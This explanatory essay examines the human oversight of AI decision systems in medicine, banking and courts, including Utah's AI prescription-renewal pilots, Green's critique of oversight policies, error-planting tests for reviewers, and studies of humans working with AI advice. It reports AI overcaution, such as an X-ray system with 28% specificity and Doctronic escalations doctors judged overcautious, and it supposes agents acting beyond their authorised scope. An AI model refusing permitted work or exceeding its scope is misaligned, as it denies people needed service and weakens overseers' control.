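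Because the system was so cautious, it recognised only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, a specificity of 28%. It would have reported on 130 patients, about one in twelve, without a radiologist seeing their X-rays. Ten of those reports would have been wrong, including one for a patient with a critical abnormality. That is an error rate of 7.7%, which sounds much worse than a sensitivity of 99.1%. A safety case should give both figures, because sensitivity covers only patients with abnormal X-rays, while the error rate covers all the reports that go out unchecked. The study was retrospective, so it estimated what automation would have done rather than observing it in use.

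### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's agreement with Doctronic closely resembles an automation scope of practice. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the medicine. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the original list included 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression.

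A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The system then checks Surescripts, a prescription database, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy; if not, a doctor takes over. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of the company's doctors. The agreement requires a log of every decision point and monthly reports to the state, which can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

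Doctronic starts by having a doctor approve every renewal, then reduces the checks in phases. Nolla Health, which launched an acne treatment app in Utah on 5 October 2026, follows a similar plan. Its app can write first prescriptions as well as renewals, but only for eight creams and similar topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

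| Phase | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The agreement requires this for the first 250 patients. | Doctors review each prescription before it goes out, for the first 100 patients. |
| 2 | The company checks 10% of cases. | The app sends prescriptions itself, and doctors review all of them afterwards, for the next 400 patients. |
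| 3 | The company checks a random sample. | Doctors check at least 10% each month. |

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* notes that Utah's Department of Commerce has released results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctors did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The system declined to renew in the remaining 28%, and doctors considered 31% of its clinical escalations overcautious.

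The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks. A second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If it had failed to ask about a new medicine, they might not have known the patient was taking one. They worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Utah has since begun an independent review, which could help most if its doctors took their own histories from some of the patients.

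No serious harm was reported in roughly the first three months of the pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers found possible weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit, but the office believes the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. It says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record, and compares the information the system has with what doctors usually have when they renew a prescription.

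The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested in April that nobody had told it about the agreement until afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in its reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The state kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, so the federal government is unlikely to stop the programme.

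In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve each of Doctronic's renewals, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot, famous as an experiment in autonomous medicine, has so far operated at A2, so its results can't show what happens when patients and pharmacists rely on the system alone.

### How many clean cases are enough

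A small number of cases can't rule out rare, serious mistakes. If a system makes a dangerous error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 in every 100,000. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 cases without a dangerous error.

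Nolla's tests have the same problem, but more severely. Before Nolla can reduce supervision, the app's prescriptions must match the doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the app must miss no "hard stops", which are cases it has to pass to a doctor because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. Suppose only five of the first 100 patients have a hard stop. An app that misses 45% of hard stops would have a 5% chance of catching all five. Nolla could estimate the miss rate much better by also testing the app on a few hundred invented patients with hard stops.

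It is reasonable to accept weaker evidence for acne creams than for heart medicines, because the usual side effects of the creams are redness and dryness. The recoverability criteria imply the same lower standard wherever mistakes are mild and easy to reverse. But a company's record with acne creams is weak evidence of whether it should prescribe anything else.

### Do limits hold for a general-purpose agent?

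Suppose a developer tests a general-purpose model before release, finds that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, and shelves the release.

The developer would be withholding authority because a test went badly, as the third view recommends. The case also shows how a general agent differs from the eye-screening system. The eye-screening system can refer the wrong patient, but its software has no output for booking an operation, so nobody needs to test whether it stays within its scope. An agent that can choose among many tools may also act outside its scope, so its safety case needs evidence that it stays within it.

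That evidence is hard to collect for an agent. A developer can test a narrow classifier on a sample of photographs from the cameras and clinics that will use it, and every photograph leads to one of three results. An agent's actions, however, change what it encounters next. An agent that chooses one of 20 tools at each of ten steps has about ten trillion possible sequences, even before counting what it types into each tool. Users also bring tasks that the tests didn't include, so the developer can't easily say what a representative sample would be.

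Long tasks make small failure rates matter more. If an agent exceeds its permissions in one step out of 1,000, and the steps are independent, it will do so at least once in 18% of 200-step tasks. Real failures probably cluster in certain situations, which could lower that percentage but would also make those situations easier to miss in testing.

A general model can still be used for a narrow job. Doctronic's system uses generative AI, but the drug list and the ban on changing doses leave it few ways to act. The bank could similarly let its agent read files from domestic firms and return only "open" or "refer", while ordinary software checks ownership and the sanctions search before opening the account. The bank would then be testing something close to a classifier. But the agent couldn't search a foreign register of its own choosing, or write to the importer for its holding company's papers,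 unless the bank tested those permissions as well.

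## The view that the institution must prove its oversight works

A safety case contains test results for the system, but seldom for the analyst who receives the files the system refers. The first three views each rely on an analyst to weigh the system's advice, give a second approval or take the cases outside its limits. The fourth view holds that the bank can't count her review as a safeguard until it has shown that she catches errors.

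Green (2021) argues for this view in detail in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term. None of the 41 requires anyone to test beforehand how well people would work with the algorithm.

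### Two flaws in relying on a reviewer

Green's first objection is that people often can't do the checking that these policies assign to them. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges err in the other direction by frequently overruling an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Frequent overrides therefore don't show that oversight works, although some European guidance treats constant agreement as the warning sign.

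Some evidence supports human oversight. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the mistakes made by a tool that screens reports of neglect. Green still thinks most research suggests otherwise, and a later section covers the experiments. His argument requires only that oversight sometimes fails and that agencies adopt it without finding out whether theirs will fail.

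His second objection is that the promise of a human reviewer makes a faulty tool easier to adopt. When critics say that the tool makes mistakes, the agency answers that a person has the final say, and nobody fixes the tool. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when people worried about its limits, the service said it was only a "second opinion". The reviewer can also take the blame when the tool fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

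Green adds that even perfect reviewers would legitimise tools that violate people's rights, such as facial recognition used for surveillance. This claim rests on a moral judgement that testing reviewers can't settle, and someone who finds such tools acceptable can still accept the rest of the argument.

### The hardest part of the job, with the least practice

Even careful reviewers can fail. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers automate whatever they can in an industrial plant and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't automate.

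One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, while a novice keeps overshooting. But skills fade without use, so after years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. She also has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, since she then has no good way of knowing which of its decisions to reject.

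Suppose the bank's system clears simple domestic firms for three years and refers only the difficult files. An analyst who joined in the second year has never handled an ordinary application, so she has little sense of what a normal furniture business looks like. The reviews may work only because her older colleagues have that experience. Bainbridge reports the same worry about plants where former manual operators were monitoring the machines.

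Bainbridge's argument about emergencies applies less well to a bank. A plant operator may have only seconds to act, but an analyst can keep the importer's account closed for a week while she investigates. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The bank loses that advantage if it gives the analyst 14 minutes per file.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The bank could have every analyst decide a few ordinary files each week without the system. This costs money, and the most reliable systems may need the most training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend her idea to the usual remedies, arguing that training and procedures can also make the problem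 worse. For instance, a bank that added a page to its procedure after every missed front company would leave its analysts less time to review files.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, but this protects the technology at the person's expense.

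One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But the designers had left out the indicator, and the managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

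The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public.

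If she is right, an analyst is most exposed to blame when her screen shows just enough for people to say afterwards that she should have noticed the error. This complicates the first view, because a list of missing searches would help the analyst catch errors but would also make it easier for the bank to blame her for the ones she missed on a busy day.

Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She writes about perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, which a later section covers.

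### Green's remedy

Green wants to move the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to assume that its oversight doesn't work until it has evidence that the oversight works. He doesn't want to abolish human review or ban algorithms.

The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, Green asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can decide mostly or entirely alone, which is close to the third view. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm may help only if research shows that it improves their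 decisions.

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must then test the combination before deployment. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then repeating them with the professionals who will use the tool. The agency may adopt the tool only if the results suggest that it improves decisions and that people can provide the oversight expected of them. After adoption, the agency must keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

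Finally, the agency publishes its justification and the evidence, and can't use the tool until the public or an elected body approves. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

A private bank has no city council, so its regulator would probably have to take on that role. A more general problem is that the burden of proof is one-sided. If the evidence is inconclusive, Green would usually have people decide alone, even though nobody has tested them either. He also acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than officials. The agency can reduce this problem by also testing its staff without the tool, since it has to show an improvement anyway.

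### What reviewers need

Financial regulators have begun to express related doubts. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than having a person in the loop. At the invented bank, the directors would then remain answerable for an account even if an analyst approved it. Accountability doesn't catch front companies by itself, but it gives the directors a reason to find out whether the review catches them.

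The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) says that reviewers need enough time for the kind of judgement involved, the expertise to challenge the system, and the authority to override it without fear of the consequences. They also need a workload that lets them pay attention.

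Polish job centres failed on most of these counts between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories, which affected how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

The bank can check most of these conditions from its staffing plan and rules, but it can't tell whether analysts catch errors from those documents or from how often analysts agree with the system. Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure is as hard to interpret as the override counts in the Brazilian design. The Supervisor calls for standard measures of whether oversight detects and corrects errors. Such measures need cases where someone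 already knows the right answer.

### Planting errors in the queue

Security screening already has a version of this test. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. The screener learns immediately whether she found the threat.

The bank could do the same with applications. A tester outside the review team copies old files, changes the identifying details and puts one known error in each. In one file, the system recommends acceptance without having searched the sanctions lists for a holding company. In another, the register entry belongs to a different firm with a similar name. Before the bank deploys the system, the analysts work through a mix of these files and error-free ones in a trial. After deployment, the tester keeps adding a few altered files to the real queue, and software prevents an account from being opened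 if an analyst approves one.

The earlier cost calculation gives a minimum catch rate of 52.5%. If the bank refers every case with a risk between about 3.1% and 10%, it needs evidence that its reviewers achieve a catch rate of at least 80%. The bank should set the pass mark before it sees any results, because a manager who has already paid for the system will be tempted to accept 70%.

A team that catches 80% of errors in the long run might, by chance, catch 84 out of 100 in a particular test. The table gives the lowest pass mark that such a team would reach less than 5% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and equally hard to catch.

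| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance that a team catching 80% passes | Chance that a team catching 90% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 50 | 45 | 4.8% | 62% |
| 100 | 87 | 4.7% | 88% |

Twenty errors are too few, since even a team that catches 90% of errors would usually fail. A hundred isn't hard to arrange. If ten analysts each decide 30 files a day, five planted files a day across the team would add less than 2% to their work and supply 100 errors in four weeks.

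The total can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 75 of the planted errors are mismatched names and 25 are missing sanctions searches. A team that catches every mismatched name but only 12 of the missing searches scores 87 and passes, although it catches 48% of the errors that matter most for the importer. The bank therefore needs a pass mark for each serious kind of error, and enough planted files of each kind.

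The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because an analyst could catch every error by holding every application. Some analysts should review the same files without the system's recommendation. If they catch 85 errors alone and 70 with the system's help, the system is making them worse at catching errors.

Bainbridge warns against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. The bank can reduce this risk by telling analysts that it plants errors and revealing each one as soon as they have decided on the file. Planted errors may still make analysts more watchful than usual, so a good result is evidence only of how well they review files while errors are being planted. The bank should therefore keep planting errors after the team has passed.

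If the team fails, the bank can allow more time per file, retrain the analysts or redesign the screen, and then test again with new errors. If the team keeps failing, the bank should stop describing the review as a safeguard. The Supervisor recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were acting autonomously when people rely heavily on its suggestions. The bank would then need the evidence that the third view requires for a system to act alone, or have to stop using the system for those files.

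### Passing the test and failing a customer

An institution can use an audit to avoid blame as easily as it can use a reviewer. The bank could plant obvious errors, warn the team which week to expect them, or publish the total but leave out the missing sanctions searches. An outside tester would make this harder, but a tester who wants the bank's business next year has a reason to be lenient. Even a test run honestly covers only errors that somebody thought of, and a new kind of front company may not resemble anything in the planted files.

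A good catch rate also doesn't help the people whose cases went wrong. If the bank refuses the importer because an analyst confused it with another firm, the importer's owners gain nothing from learning that reviewers caught 90 of 100 errors. They need to reach someone who can check the right register entry and reverse the refusal. The European Union paper points out that sampling has the same limitation, because nobody may notice an error in a case outside the sample. It recommends clear ways to appeal.

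Green is sceptical of relying on appeals because many people lack the knowledge or means to use them, and the harm may be done before anyone responds. These are good reasons not to substitute appeals for testing, but they don't justify leaving appeals out. The bank can also test its appeals process by submitting invented complaints about refusals it knows to be wrong, then measuring how many its staff reverse and how long they take.

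## Do people with AI advice decide better than either alone?

Planted errors show how many of the system's mistakes the analysts catch. The bank also needs to know whether analysts make better decisions with the system than without it, and better decisions than the system would make alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that researchers call the first gain "augmentation" and the second "synergy". Synergy is harder to achieve because the pair has to beat both the person alone and the AI alone.

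### One analyst, two answers

Suppose an analyst has to clear or hold 100 applications. She would get 70 right alone, and the system would get 85. When she sees its recommendations, she follows 78 of the 85 correct ones and overrules three of the 15 wrong ones, so she gets 81 right.

With the system's advice, the person made 11 more correct decisions than she did alone, but four fewer than the system did alone, because she corrected three of its errors and introduced seven of her own. A person with AI advice can do better than the system alone only by correcting more errors than they introduce.

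On the first view, a person decides in any case, so the bank can compare 81 with 70. On the third view, it should compare 81 with 85 and ask why it is paying for her review. The review may be worth paying for because some mistakes cost more than others. If the three errors she corrected involved front companies and the seven she introduced were holds on honest firms, then at the earlier costs of 20 and 1 her review saved 60 and lost 7.

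Neither comparison shows how well the analyst used the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance, which means recognizing whether advice is correct and acting accordingly. The analyst under-relied on the advice by rejecting it in 7 of the 85 cases where it was correct (8%), and over-relied on it by accepting it in 12 of the 15 cases where it was wrong (80%).

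She agreed with the system 90 times in total. A colleague who also agreed 90 times, but followed all 85 correct recommendations and only five wrong ones, would get 95 applications right. A manager who tracks only the agreement rate couldn't tell the two apart. Asking both employees how much they trust the system wouldn't help much either, since people can trust a system highly without checking whether it is right in a particular case.

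In 20 of the 22 studies, participants worked in several steps, typically deciding alone first and then again after seeing the advice, so the researchers could see which decisions the advice changed. However, 20 of the studies also used novices, so the best measurements of reliance come mostly from people who don't do the job.

### What the experiments show on average

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall difference between people with AI and the better of the two alone, so the shortfall might have been disappearing.

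Newer evidence suggests it wasn't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. These papers are all about generative AI, whereas the earlier ones were mostly about older kinds of AI.

| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
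| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

The second row of the table rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, so more than nine in ten can't show whether the person improved on the AI. The results also vary widely between experiments, so either average is a poor prediction for a particular bank.

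The gain of 0.53 may be somewhat too high. The analysis left out unpublished work, and the pattern of results suggests that small studies may have exaggerated the benefit. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on a different family of models check more, but they acknowledge that different models can make similar mistakes.

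### Doctors who improved on bad advice

An average doesn't show what people do with a poor recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The doctors decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI finds 100 similar cases in past records, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate. The recommendation can be wrong if the patients who received a mild treatment were healthier in ways the records don't show.

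Sivaraman and colleagues first tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients. They scored each way of choosing treatments on survival (15 points if the patient lived, minus 15 if the patient died) and on changes in the severity of illness. Following the AI's recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the original doctors' decisions.

That advantage fell sharply in complex cases. The AI scored 1.43 points below the doctors when the plausible treatments differed widely, as they did for 40% of the patients, and 2.98 points below when patients had abnormal results in several body systems. Neither shortfall was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it, but the drop from simpler cases was significant for both kinds of complex case. Severity alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the AI's estimated advantage was still 2.37 points among the most severely ill.

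The researchers then ran an experiment with 228 critical-care physicians in the United States, using six complex cases drawn from real patients. Each physician decided four to six cases, choosing from 14 to 16 treatments, and saw AI advice on all but one case. Five specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's output. A choice was optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

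The physicians received advice in one of three formats, assigned at random. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and the third saw one to three options to avoid.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
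| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No advice format led to significantly better or worse decisions than having no advice. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.077 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Specialists did significantly better with it than when told which options to avoid, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049) in the preregistered analysis, which used their full seven-point ratings.

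More surprisingly, physicians who saw a recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice, so they weren't ignoring it. The increase wasn't significantly smaller when the advice was poor, which is a sign of over-reliance.

Many physicians adapted poor advice instead of accepting or rejecting it. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and looked at choices one step away from the AI's. The share of these adjacent choices rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor, though this rise wasn't significant by itself, and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good. Physicians tended to accept the AI's plan for fluids and change its plan for vasopressors. With poor advice,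 adjacent choices were optimal much more often than choices further away.

A few physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me". The lists seem to have distracted people instead, and some physicians complained about conflicting options shown with similar confidence.

The researchers added the analysis of adjacent choices after collecting the data, and it covers only six cases. Its result also depends on where the best treatment was on the grid. Moving part of the way towards a poor recommendation helps if the best treatment is next to the recommended one, but does harm if the best treatment is in the opposite direction. The bank's analyst also has a middle option when the system wrongly recommends accepting the importer, which is to ask for more documents.

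The study gives no reason to think that listing several treatments, as the FDA used to prefer, protects against bad advice. Physicians who saw a list of options chose one of the listed treatments 38.5% of the time, up from 15.6% without advice, whether the options were good or poor. They didn't do significantly worse than physicians who saw a single recommendation.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

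The sepsis physicians worked from written cases, but Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI advice during real visits. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training plus an internship, see patients on their own and type their notes into a computer. A tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and displays a colored signal. Green means no concern, yellow means there is a comment the officer can open, and red is a warning she must acknowledge before continuing. She can still disregard the warning, so the tool works at A1.

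WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. She listened to his chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Penda gave the tool to half its officers in early 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Physicians who didn't know which visits had involved the tool rated a random sample of the notes. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

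In the first month, officers who saw the tool's red alerts left the problems unresolved almost as often as officers whose alerts it recorded but didn't show. The share left unresolved fell substantially after Penda had colleagues coach the officers and told each officer how she ranked on unresolved alerts. This was reasonable because Penda had reviewed the alerts and found most of them good, but ranking people by how rarely they overrule a system also rewards them for following its mistakes.

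A randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), then measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

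After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference wasn't significant, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients were in the AI group.

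The tool did improve the records. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the officer had used it. But better notes don't necessarily mean better care, and Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics. The trial was also too small to settle whether patients benefit, because most people who visit these clinics recover anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

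The trial provides unusually direct evidence of how professionals respond to warnings. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 28.4% of cases. So relying too little on the advice was probably a bigger problem than relying on it too much, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

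Neither study can show synergy, because neither tested the AI alone. It isn't clear how to run such a test, since the model's only input is what an officer has found by examining the patient. The bank's system can fetch a register entry without an analyst, so the bank can and should test it alone.

### A risk score that judges could ignore

Advice can also fail to change decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no payment in advance, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. It comes with a recommendation that the judge may ignore.

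*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which, for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, staff gave the judge the scores only in even-numbered cases. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the scores had a negligible overall effect on the decisions and on defendants' later behavior. They led to more lenient decisions for women and hardly affected those for men.

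These results show only whether advice improves on the unaided person's decisions. Comparing the advised person with the AI alone is harder because the trial included no cases decided by the scores alone. The court also can't observe how someone who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) offers a statistical method for comparing the judge alone, the judge with the scores and the scores alone, using only assumptions that the trial's design guarantees.

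Another complication is that a judge who ignores a score may be stubborn or may know something the score leaves out. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial of the same assessment in Utah, where judges make the first decision from files, without a live hearing. The researchers obtained the files, so they can examine much of what the judges knew when they agreed or disagreed with the score.

### What changes after a year with the system

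Most experiments last an afternoon, but an analyst might use the same system for years. She may come to trust it too much, stop reading its alerts or learn which of its recommendations to doubt. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes. It defines four effects to measure these changes. This table illustrates them with the analyst who gets 70 applications right alone and 81 with advice. The last two figures in the table are also invented.

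| The analyst's experience | Applications she gets right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| She has never had the system | 70 |
| She sees its advice for the first time | 81 |
| She has had it for a year and still has it | 77 |
| She has had it for a year and now works without it | 64 |

- **The immediate effect** is the gain on first use: 81 − 70 = 11.
- **The habituation effect** is the change that comes from getting used to the advice: 77 − 81 = −4.
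- **The global effect** is the gain from having the system all along instead of never having it: 77 − 70 = 7. It is also the sum of the first two effects.
- **The skilling effect** shows what past use has done to her unaided work: 64 − 70 = −6.

A one-day trial would measure the immediate gain of 11, but after a year the bank would gain only 7. The bank could also overestimate the gain if it gave the system to every analyst and then hid the advice on a few random files. It would compare 77 with 64 and report a gain of 13, but nearly half of that would come from the analyst having become worse at working alone.

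The Dane County trial gave the judge scores in some cases and not in others, so the judge could have carried lessons from cases with scores over to cases without them. The researchers tested for this and found no evidence of it, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigned the trial's cases to simulated judges to examine how an experiment's design can distort the estimated effect.

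Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that separates the four effects. Some people always have the system, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and others lose it at different times. At any point, researchers can compare people who have just gained or lost the system with people who have never used it. The bank could run this trial with its own analysts, but it would have to start before everyone has the system.

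Direct evidence on loss of skill is still limited. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on automated reasoning could erode officers' skills. They cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which reported a risk that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI. That study was observational, so it can't rule out other causes as firmly as a randomised trial could.

Penda's earlier study suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which an officer's first notes triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues interpret as officers learning to avoid the errors. This is plausible because an officer who keeps seeing warnings about missing vital signs will probably start recording them. But Penda was also adjusting the tool during the first month, which could have reduced the number of alerts. The officers also still had the tool, so the figures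 don't show how well they would have worked without it.

### Which decisions gain and which suffer

The most consistent predictor of a gain is whether the person or the AI does better alone, but it has opposite effects on gains over people alone and gains over AI alone. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people with AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger of the two. In the 2024 analysis, adding a person in those cases usually made the result worse than the AI's own.

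Both results make sense in the bank's example. Suppose a new version of the system gets 95 of 100 applications right, and the analyst still rejects 8% of its correct recommendations and catches 20% of its mistakes. She would then get about 88 right, which is 18 more than she would alone (up from 11) and seven fewer than the system would alone (up from four). Better AI could therefore make human review look more successful compared with people working alone but less worthwhile compared with the system working alone, unless people also get better at deciding when to overrule it.

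The evidence is less clear when the person performs better than the AI. In these cases, the 2024 analysis found that pairs did better than either alone. The sepsis physicians fit that pattern, though their gain over unaided physicians wasn't significant. The 2026 analysis found no comparable advantage over people alone. A pair that outperforms the stronger person also outperforms the AI, so the two analyses disagree about the situation in which synergy had seemed most likely.

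The results also depend on the kind of work. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, but better on creative tasks such as writing. In the newer analysis, AI alone clearly outperformed people on decisions, while the two were closer on creative work. Clearing or holding an application is a decision, so the bank should expect advice to improve its analysts' performance but shouldn't assume that analysts with advice will outperform the system alone.

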